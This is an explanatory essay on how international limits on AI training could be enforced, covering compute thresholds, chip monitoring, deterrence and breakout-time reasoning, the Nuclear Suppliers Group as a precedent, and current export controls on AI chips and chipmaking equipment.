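# How Little Global Coordination Could Enforce Limits on AI

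## What it takes to enforce a limit on AI across borders

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule, shared by several countries, that forbids or restricts some AI activity. Most proposals would forbid training, the long computation that produces a new AI model, above a set size. No government stands above the states, so when one of them breaks the rule, the others have to stop it themselves or set up an organization that can. Breaking a limit is called defection, whether the defector is a state that agreed to the limit, a state that never joined (a non-party), or a company or group inside a state.

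The two leading AI powers have so far done little more than talk. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and on a channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That is a limit on AI, at least in form, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and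 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What a limit measures, and why chips are the usual handle

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule bans an activity or requires a licence or monitoring for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that name a threshold for a ban on training, with a thousandfold range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would first produce a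 dangerous system.

FLOP measure a total amount of computation, as kilowatt-hours measure a total amount of electricity. Hardware speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The total computation is the speed multiplied by the running time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. Ten thousand H100s, if they worked as efficiently, would reach 10^24 in little more than a day. A ban on large training runs therefore also needs a limit on how many chips anyone may operate without monitoring, which the draft sets at 16 H100-equivalents.

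Progress in AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons to focus on chips. First, large clusters are visible. Even in 2024, they held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and sat in buildings the size of several football fields. Second, whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Third, inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Fourth, very few firms can make them.

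Limits on training compute have weaknesses. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly if anybody could predict it before training. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so each year developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. And satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

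### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, which they divide into three tasks. The first is to keep monitored chips from forbidden use. Inspectors have many tools for this, from cameras and power meters to rerunning a sample of the declared work, and as a last resort they can have the power cut. The second is to bring new chips under monitoring by following each one from the factory until somebody installs it in a monitored facility. The third is to find hidden chips, which succeeds only when every facility above the threshold is known.

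Declared capacity is the chips that a regime has been told about, and hidden capacity is the rest. If no new chips can be diverted into hidden capacity, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when a country joins. If that search fails, inspectors monitor only the chips that owners chose to declare. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They also expect the search to be the first enforcement task to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, because the buildings that house small clusters look ordinary.

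The analysis is technical and ends at detecting violations. It leaves open who would run the controls and what would happen after someone finds a violation.

### Five defectors

The answer depends a good deal on who the violator is, because a measure that stops one kind may do nothing to another.

A small state might stay outside the agreement and attract foreign developers' data centres with land, cheap power and little scrutiny. If it makes no chips, it has to import every one. The developers using its data centres may be far more powerful than the state itself. For example, TechRadar reports that the US Commerce Department has added restrictions on overseas data centres to deal with Chinese organisations that rent computing capacity abroad without buying the restricted hardware.

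Limits are harder to enforce on a rich state that hides chips. Such a state could sign the agreement and declare most of its data centres but hide the rest. An export ban would not take away chips it already owns, and the police who should look for them work for the government that hid them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance about a country that undermines its own search for hidden chips.

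A supplier can break the agreement without training any AI itself, by selling chips or chipmaking machines to buyers the other suppliers have agreed to refuse. It may do this for revenue, or because it suspects its partners are already selling. The danger comes from what the buyers can then do.

A great power that withdraws breaks the limit openly. Scher and colleagues say that the methods in their draft for uncovering secret violations do not prevent overt ones. They worry in particular about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member, and then leaves. Chips typically stay useful for only a few years, but factories keep producing them, so the draft sets stricter rules for transfers of chipmaking equipment than for transfers of chips.

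The last case is a private group with a small cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a start-up or a wealthy sect could afford. With that many chips, the group would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, as calculated above, though better algorithms could give it a dangerous system well before then. Finding the cluster would be up to the police of the country where it is located, if they are willing.

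### When defection does not pay

Suppose a government weighs whether to cheat in secret. Let G be what it gains, compared with compliance, if nobody catches it in time; let L be what it loses, also compared with compliance, if somebody does; and let p be the chance of detection. The expected return on cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Defection does not pay when this is negative, which is to say when

p > G / (G + L).

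With G = 10 and L = 30, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/40, or 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, the government's expected gain (0.75 × 10 = 7.5) equals its expected loss (0.25 × 30 = 7.5). Inspectors therefore don't need to catch most cheats if the penalty is heavy enough. Tripling L to 90 would lower the required chance to 10 percent.

The formula assumes that a cheat loses its gain when caught. If it keeps its gain of 10 and suffers a penalty of 30, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/30, or one third, to deter it. If the gain it keeps is larger than the penalty, no amount of inspection will deter it.

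Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival powers. In the worked example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. G is then 0.7 and L is 1.5, so a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. These payoffs are illustrations, not estimates. Even at that detection chance, a government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged its chances or did not mind the penalty, would escape detection about 68 times in 100.

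Cutting the success rate of secret advances to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring under Gan's formula, and neither country in the example would accept that much. The most that either would accept would catch about half of the secret advances that begin at the start of the pause.

### Breakout time

The deterrence condition fails when a violation brings a decisive gain that nobody can reverse. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that even a short violation at scale might let an actor do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. G then becomes very large. If G is 1,000 and L is still 30, the required chance of detection rises to 97 percent. L may also shrink towards zero, because a penalty needs somebody strong enough to impose it, and an actor with a decisive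 advantage can ignore sanctions.

What matters in that case is whether the others can act before the violation succeeds. Breakout time is the time a defector needs, from the start of the violation, to reach the forbidden result. The others can prevent that result only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors notice after ten, that leaves two months to establish the facts, agree on a response and carry it out.

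Breakout time also shrinks during a pause. In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. If it secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause even though neither trains a better model. A detection system that takes ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. A slow response also shortens the time the pause can hold, from about 19 months if the leader responds instantly to about 11 if its response takes two months.

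The crux is whether a breakout would be decisive, and opinions differ. In Gan's calibration, the laggard overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach the final milestone, an AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The breakout is decisive only if the laggard can use its temporary lead, for instance to coerce or disable the leader. Someone who doubts that it can may put more trust in penalties. Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence built by anyone anywhere to threaten everybody, so they can put almost no trust in penalties that come afterwards. They consider lengthening the breakout time by having countries dismantle their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against it so that people can keep using existing AI, and accept a shorter warning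 in return.

Stronger states cause most of the difficulty in meeting these two conditions. The small host state and the supplier that breaks ranks mostly want money, so other countries can deter them with penalties that outweigh their gains. A private group is subject to ordinary criminal law, and having only a small cluster slows its work. If a rich state hides chips, other countries have to be quick both to detect them and to respond. If a great power withdraws, the withdrawal itself alerts other countries, and enforcement then depends entirely on whether anyone is able and willing to respond.

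### Eight enforcement powers

An enforcement power is something an actor may do to make others comply. The designs for enforcing AI limits combine eight of them.

1. Exchange information. States tell each other about large training runs, chip stocks or accidents. The US–China dialogue stops here.
2. Refuse supplies jointly. Countries that make a needed good and agree on the conditions for exporting it form a supplier group. It works where there is a chokepoint, a stage of production in the hands of so few firms or countries that they can cut off everyone else.
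3. Inspect declared sites. Inspectors visit the data centres and factories that a state has listed, or stay there permanently.
4. Make challenge inspections. Inspectors go at short notice to a site that the state has not declared.
5. Impose agreed penalties. Members settle in advance what a violator will suffer, such as tariffs, sanctions or visa bans.
6. Bind a state that objects. A majority, a council or an official takes a decision that holds even for a member that voted against it or had no vote.
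7. Sabotage or use force. States disable chips, data centres or power supplies by cyberattack, covert action or bombing.
8. Own the facilities. A common body possesses the chips or data centres and decides what runs on them.

The order runs roughly from the lightest intrusion on a state's independence to the heaviest, but the later measures do not depend on the earlier ones. A state can sabotage a rival's data centre without having inspected one, and a supplier group can refuse chips to a country that has signed no agreement.

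### Thin and thick designs

A thin design pools few powers among few states for a single purpose, while a thick one pools many powers in a standing authority. How thick a design is depends on who holds the powers as well as how many there are. For example, two rival states can inspect each other's data centres without creating a new authority, whereas giving the job to an agency with its own inspectors, budget and right of entry does create one.

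For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues is hard to classify. It is thin for the United States and China but fairly thick for the other members. It leaves large data centres in private hands, and its governing council begins with only those two countries, each with a veto. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, on the spot. Neither country therefore has to accept a decision it dislikes, but the other members do because they have no vote on the council. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body alone can change the thresholds for thirty days.

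The number of states a design needs also matters. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without global enforcement. A supplier group needs only the countries at the chokepoint, not the consent of those it refuses to supply. Small groups agree more easily, but they leave more countries outside, which members can restrain only by refusing supplies, imposing penalties or using force. Even a pact between two governments, with no staff, claims one of the gravest powers on the list if it reserves the right to bomb a third country's data centres.

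## The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The best-known supplier group is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members, now 48 governments, have agreed on conditions for exporting reactors, enrichment plants, nuclear materials and many of the tools for making them. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, puts this trade at about $15 billion a year. The group uses only the two lightest of the eight enforcement powers, exchanging information and jointly refusing supplies. Its record therefore gives some idea of how much a group with very limited enforcement powers can achieve.

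### Origins

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its members to supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are accounting rules and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing such material, but the treaty does not define that phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen actual or potential suppliers held informal meetings in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They also wanted common terms of sale, so that competition between exporters would be fair.

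The Zangger Committee drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards. Its decisions are not legally binding. Each member declares that it will follow them and does so through its own export law, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). The committee has 39 members and last amended its list in November 2025. Its conditions leave a large gap because a buyer outside the NPT must accept safeguards only on its imports and on the nuclear material it makes or uses with them, and may run other facilities without inspection.

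India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed a more basic problem. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. India said that the explosion was peaceful too, and Hibbs thinks the Canadian agreement may have allowed it. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London. France was an important addition because it had not joined the NPT. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991.

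The group became active again in the early 1990s, after evidence emerged that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought industrial goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build goods that the trigger list did cover. According to the group's own history, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members responded in 1992 by adopting a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. They also closed the gap that the Zangger Committee had left. Since then, a country without recognised nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, present and future, before it can buy anything on the trigger list.

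### How a refusal works

An exporter applies to its own government for a licence. If the item is on the trigger list, the government should grant the licence only after the buyer's government has formally promised not to use the goods in an explosive, to protect them physically, and to obtain the same promises from anyone it passes them on to. For dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, the licensing government checks whether they might end up in a weapons programme or an uninspected plant. Two later additions give governments more discretion. Since 1994 a supplier has been expected to refuse even a party to the NPT if it is not satisfied that the sale is safe, and since 2004 a "catch-all" clause has covered goods on neither list when the buyer may want them for a weapons programme.

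A refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier. Members therefore notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and the others agree not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut policy". It requires only consultation, so a member can still approve the sale afterward.

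Reliable notifications of refusals can keep suppliers from selling by assuring each that the others are refusing too. In an invented example, two suppliers could each sell a buyer the last machine it needs for a bomb. The order is worth 10 to a supplier that fills it alone, or 5 to each if they share it, and each loses 15 in security if the buyer gets a bomb. If both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one sells, it ends with 10 − 15 = −5 and the other with −15. If both sell, each ends with 5 − 15 = −10. A supplier therefore does better to refuse if it expects the other to refuse (0 against −5), but to sell if it expects the other to sell (−10 against −15).

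Now suppose the buyer is a friend of one supplier, which would lose only 4 if the buyer got the bomb. That supplier does better by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 0 if the other refuses, and 1 instead of −4 if the other sells, so no notification will change its decision.

The group could not do much about such a member. It has no treaty, no general budget and no formal secretariat, so Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers. Members make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the guidelines, but they do not decide on licences together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls licensing the prerogative of each state and says that it has no mechanism for limiting supply. It leaves inspections to the IAEA. In 2005 the members agreed on a procedure for suspending sales, through national decisions, to a buyer that breaks its safeguards agreement,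 but they have no penalty for a member that sells when it shouldn't.

### India, Pakistan and the Khan network

By 2005 the United States saw India as a counterweight to China and wanted to resume nuclear trade with it. The 1992 rule, which the United States had itself pressed for, prevented this because India has nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT and does not accept inspection of all its facilities. In September 2008, under direct American pressure, the members agreed by consensus to let suppliers sell to India's civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

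The waiver can be defended on the ground that it gave inspectors access to more of India's plants. But the group granted it to the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, and did so because its most powerful member wanted it to. The waiver would also be very hard to undo, because revoking it would require consensus, the same rule that should have protected the guidelines. Hibbs counts at least ten supplier states that have since signed nuclear agreements with India. As of 2024, however, plans for twelve power plants with American and French companies had not led to any construction, and officials in the supplier countries mostly blamed India's terms for liability after an accident.

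China's reactor sales to Pakistan are a different kind of failure, because China never asked for a waiver. Pakistan is also outside the NPT and doesn't accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities. China has kept exporting nuclear power plants to it over the objections of many other members, and says that it concluded all the supply agreements before 1992. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) exempt contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992. They also allow exceptional transfers that are essential for the safe operation of existing plants, and Russia gave safety as its reason when it supplied reactor fuel to India after 1992. Neither exemption is unreasonable in itself, but the exporting government decides whether its own sale qualifies, and a member that disagrees has nowhere to appeal.

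China's position resembles that of the second supplier in the example above. Like Pakistan, it has India as a rival, and it probably sees less danger in a well-supplied Pakistan than most members do. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, provides some statistical support for this reasoning with a dataset linking sensitive nuclear transfers to the suppliers' strategic characteristics. Selling a power reactor is much less dangerous than handing over enrichment technology, but in both cases the seller weighs the harm to itself.

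The third episode involved a smuggling network more than a government's open sales. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran his country's uranium enrichment programme, which used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Much of the know-how was stolen, and export licences cannot control copied drawings.

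Buyers evaded the suppliers' controls in two ways. First, they bought items that were not yet listed. The Zangger Committee added further detail on centrifuges to its list only in 1984, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no dual-use list before 1992, so for years a buyer could order unfinished parts and the machine tools to finish them without buying a listed item. Second, they worked through countries outside the group. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates was a member.

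Pakistan confirmed in 2004 that Khan had shared the technology. The suppliers adopted the catch-all clause the same year, which dealt with the first gap, at least on paper. They could do nothing about the second because they have no authority over non-members. The United Nations Security Council, a much thicker design than the suppliers' thin one, addressed it with Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to control exports that could help anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

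### Whether supply controls slowed the spread of the bomb

Two studies in *International Security* reach rather different conclusions. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete, and spread more slowly when great powers make the suppliers act as a cartel. Competition lets a buyer play suppliers off against each other for better prices and looser conditions. Great powers can stop this if they dominate the market and are not too hostile to each other.

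Gheorghe tests the theory on three periods and on case studies of India, South Korea and Romania. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the market was open, or about one every four years. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, or about one every eight years. Only one did so in the 24 years from 1991 to 2014, and another state gave up its weapons in that period.

The pattern fits, but it rests on ten states, and other things changed in the same decades, such as most countries joining the NPT and some having allies whose nuclear weapons protected them. The group itself also deserves little credit for the second period, because it did not meet for most of it. Gheorghe credits the United States and the Soviet Union, which were by then on good enough terms to restrain other suppliers. The publisher's summary of Gheorghe's argument in *Market of Doom* names Brazil and Iraq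 as latecomers that suppliers jointly refused. Iraq fits this account less well, because it managed to buy a great deal before 1991.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviews the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to see whether states needed the controlled goods. He finds that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted fourteen countries that obtained centrifuges with minimal resources and concluded that access to the technology had stopped being the main constraint by the 1970s or 1980s. MIT News reports that today's controls would not have stopped the past programmes either. If most states that could build a bomb have not done so, they presumably did not want one badly enough, and Kemp advises governments to work on states' motivations.

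The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Gheorghe counts bombs, whereas Kemp examines the ability to make one key machine, which a country may have without using. Neither study isolates what the Nuclear Suppliers Group contributed. I think crediting the group with keeping the number of nuclear states at nine would be too generous. Refusals to sell did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, but probably delayed determined buyers, raised their costs and forced them into smuggling, which exposed them to discovery.

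### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Other supplier groups work in much the same way. The Australia Group covers goods for making chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has fixed criteria for entry, but meeting them does not guarantee admission. South Asian Voices' *Criteria Based Approach Will Not Help Pakistan Join NSG* describes how Kazakhstan had difficulty getting in even though it claimed to meet them all. Members can still agree on tighter rules, and they recently did so for automated machines that build DNA and RNA. The controls used to cover machines that can produce continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, and now cover those that can produce more than 500.

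The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods, including electronics, which makes it the obvious place for controls on AI chips. Russia is a member, and each member can block a decision. In 2024 the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies there, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the arrangement still took decisions in 2025, as did the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the controls that were reportedly blocked are the kind that a limit on AI would need.

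The European Union got around the obstacle through commitments that its member states accepted outside the consensus decisions. The Commission added the goods covered by these commitments to a separate section of the EU's own control list, beginning in 2025 with quantum computers and very powerful chips. In November 2026 it added more chips designed for data centres and more chipmaking equipment. Like-minded governments can thus keep updating controls without Russia, but they lose the advantage of binding Russia to the same list.

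The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the same weakness. Russia, China and the United States each have a veto, and the group has made no decision on new members since 2018. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016, and China will not admit India unless Pakistan also gets a path to membership.

### The cartel objection

States outside the group have long complained that rich countries with nuclear technology use the group to keep everyone else behind. India called the group an unjust cartel for three decades. These states had no say in the guidelines but must meet them to buy from members, and the group's meetings are confidential. Critics also object that the NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it made and tested a device before 1967. Batool argues in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* that the group needs clear rules for admitting states outside the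 NPT and should ensure that developing countries vulnerable to climate change get fair access to nuclear energy.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group replies that safeguards open up nuclear trade. A supplier can responsibly sell a reactor only if somebody checks what the buyer does with it, so accepting inspection gives a country access to the market. The group says that its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the NPT, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. It adds that most members are also major importers and must give the same assurances as other buyers.

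This is a good answer to the charge that the group exists to hold poor countries back, though the evidence for it comes from the group itself. It answers the charge of unequal treatment less well. India kept its weapons and its uninspected facilities and still got access, because a great power wanted it as a partner. India's view of the group softened as it drew closer to the United States, and it now wants to join.

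### Do AI chips meet the conditions?

The nuclear experience suggests that a supplier group can succeed only if the good has few suppliers, officials can describe it on a list, and the suppliers share an interest in refusing to supply it.

AI chips do well on the first condition because very few firms can make advanced ones, and no country could produce them with the modest means that were enough for a basic centrifuge. Having fewer suppliers gives a buyer fewer ways to make them compete. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer who picks four suppliers at a time to bid against each other can arrange 210 contests if there are ten suppliers, but only five if there are five. The number of chip suppliers may grow, however. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments, and as nuclear technology spread it had to bring in more, each with a veto.

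The second condition is mostly met too. The EU list scores chips by peak computing power, multiplying operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, and controls on the most powerful chips begin at 6,000. A customs officer can look up a chip's score more easily than they can work out what a machine tool is for. But it is still possible to do what Iraq did and buy goods that fall below the list's thresholds. The November update covers data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 if they have enough computing power for their area, but ten chips scoring just under 1,600 would match one H100 in raw speed, though they would work together less efficiently.

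The weak point of a similar group for AI chips is shared interest among its members. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals but cooperated on nuclear exports because neither wanted more nuclear states. The United States and China could perhaps cooperate in the same way to keep dangerous AI out of third countries, but they would find it much harder to agree to refuse chips to each other. A group without China would avoid a Chinese veto, but refusing chips to China would give it a strong reason to build up its own chip industry and later sell to the other buyers the group refused.

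A nuclear buyer that accepts safeguards has a standard way to obtain supplies because the IAEA can inspect its plants. No international body inspects data centres, so a group of chip suppliers would have to rely on its own checks and buyers' promises.

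## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines

Some governments already block sales of AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. The United States began in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023. They acted to hold back China, and their controls do not limit what the suppliers themselves may train. But these controls are the closest thing to a working supplier group for AI chips, so their record gives some idea of how well such a group could keep computing power from a determined buyer.

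### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has them manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The factories depend on a few toolmakers. The hardest tool to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML is its only supplier, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. They can print fairly fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

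| Stage | Main firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
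| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan |

### Whose agreement would be enough

A country that wants to make advanced chips needs every stage of production, so suppliers can stop it by cutting off its access to any one stage. But this works only if every country with a capable firm at that stage refuses to supply it.

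The Netherlands alone can keep another country from building a state-of-the-art chip factory, because nobody else sells EUV machines. The country could still import finished chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together stop those imports, since their firms make the advanced processors. South Korea and the United States could also stop them without Taiwan, by selling memory only on condition that the finished chips did not go to that country. Even without EUV machines or imported chips, the country could make weaker chips on older equipment. To prevent that, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would all have to withhold their chipmaking tools.

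Closing all three routes therefore requires action by five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Other governments could add pressure, such as Germany, which is home to Zeiss, the maker of the mirrors in ASML's machines. But Germany's cooperation is unnecessary if the Netherlands already refuses to export the machines.

Five governments is a small group, fewer than the seven that founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But China claims Taiwan and most states do not recognise Taiwan, so giving it a seat in a formal group would be difficult, especially if China were also a member. The five can cut off a small state that hosts foreign data centres from the supply chain, but they can only slow China down, because it has its own firms at most stages. A limit that covers China, or any country China might supply, would therefore need China as a sixth member.

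### How the controls grew

The Dutch blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Broader controls followed on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. BIS tightened the rules a year later, partly through its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

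If the United States acted alone and Applied Materials had to refuse a Chinese order that Tokyo Electron was free to fill, the American firm would lose the sale with little effect on China. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for some of ASML's better DUV machines, and Japan did the same for a range of its own equipment.

The US government also claims the power to control some foreign-made items without allied consent. Under its foreign direct product rules, US export law covers an item made abroad if it is the product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on them, and is going to a restricted destination or company. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so this claim covers much of the industry. BIS added two such rules in December 2024, along with new controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry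 and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes their aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

American policy has since changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2025, soon after a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies.

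The clearest reversal came in January 2026, when BIS relaxed its policy for licensing exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the Blackwell series. The Federal Register notice, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from American orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government takes a 25 percent cut of the sales, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. These terms protect American customers, raise public revenue and screen out some users, but they do not limit the size of the models that approved Chinese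 buyers may train.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2026, would use the American claim of authority over foreign goods to pressure allies into matching US export controls. It covers EUV machines and DUV immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the US government would first negotiate with its allies for comparable controls. It would have 150 days after enactment to determine whether the talks had succeeded, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If the talks failed and further delay would materially harm US national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign manufacturers itself.

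The Dutch government called this US attempt to control ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+, and the company expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

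Servicing was another point of dispute. Chipmaking machines need repairs, spare parts and software updates, so a supplier that stops providing these can reduce output from machines it sold years ago. The Senate bill would have denied licences for servicing at designated Chinese plants. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package with a softer version that requires US permission for servicing rather than banning it outright. Congress had not yet passed the package.

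The act would go further than a joint refusal because the US government would be binding a state that objects, which is the sixth of the eight enforcement powers. The Dutch could be the ones to lose the sales, even though they would have no vote through a common institution.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried persuasion on a larger scale. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to data centres, and to reduce dependence on the stages that China controls. India joined in February 2026. The European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece followed in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

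On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, uses "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. The US government has used that name since an executive order by President Trump, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

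The Declaration defines "sensitive technologies" as goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful advantage. Its definition of "critical infrastructure" includes the ports, power systems and digital platforms that the supply chains depend on. The signatories affirm that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover policy frameworks that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI itself.

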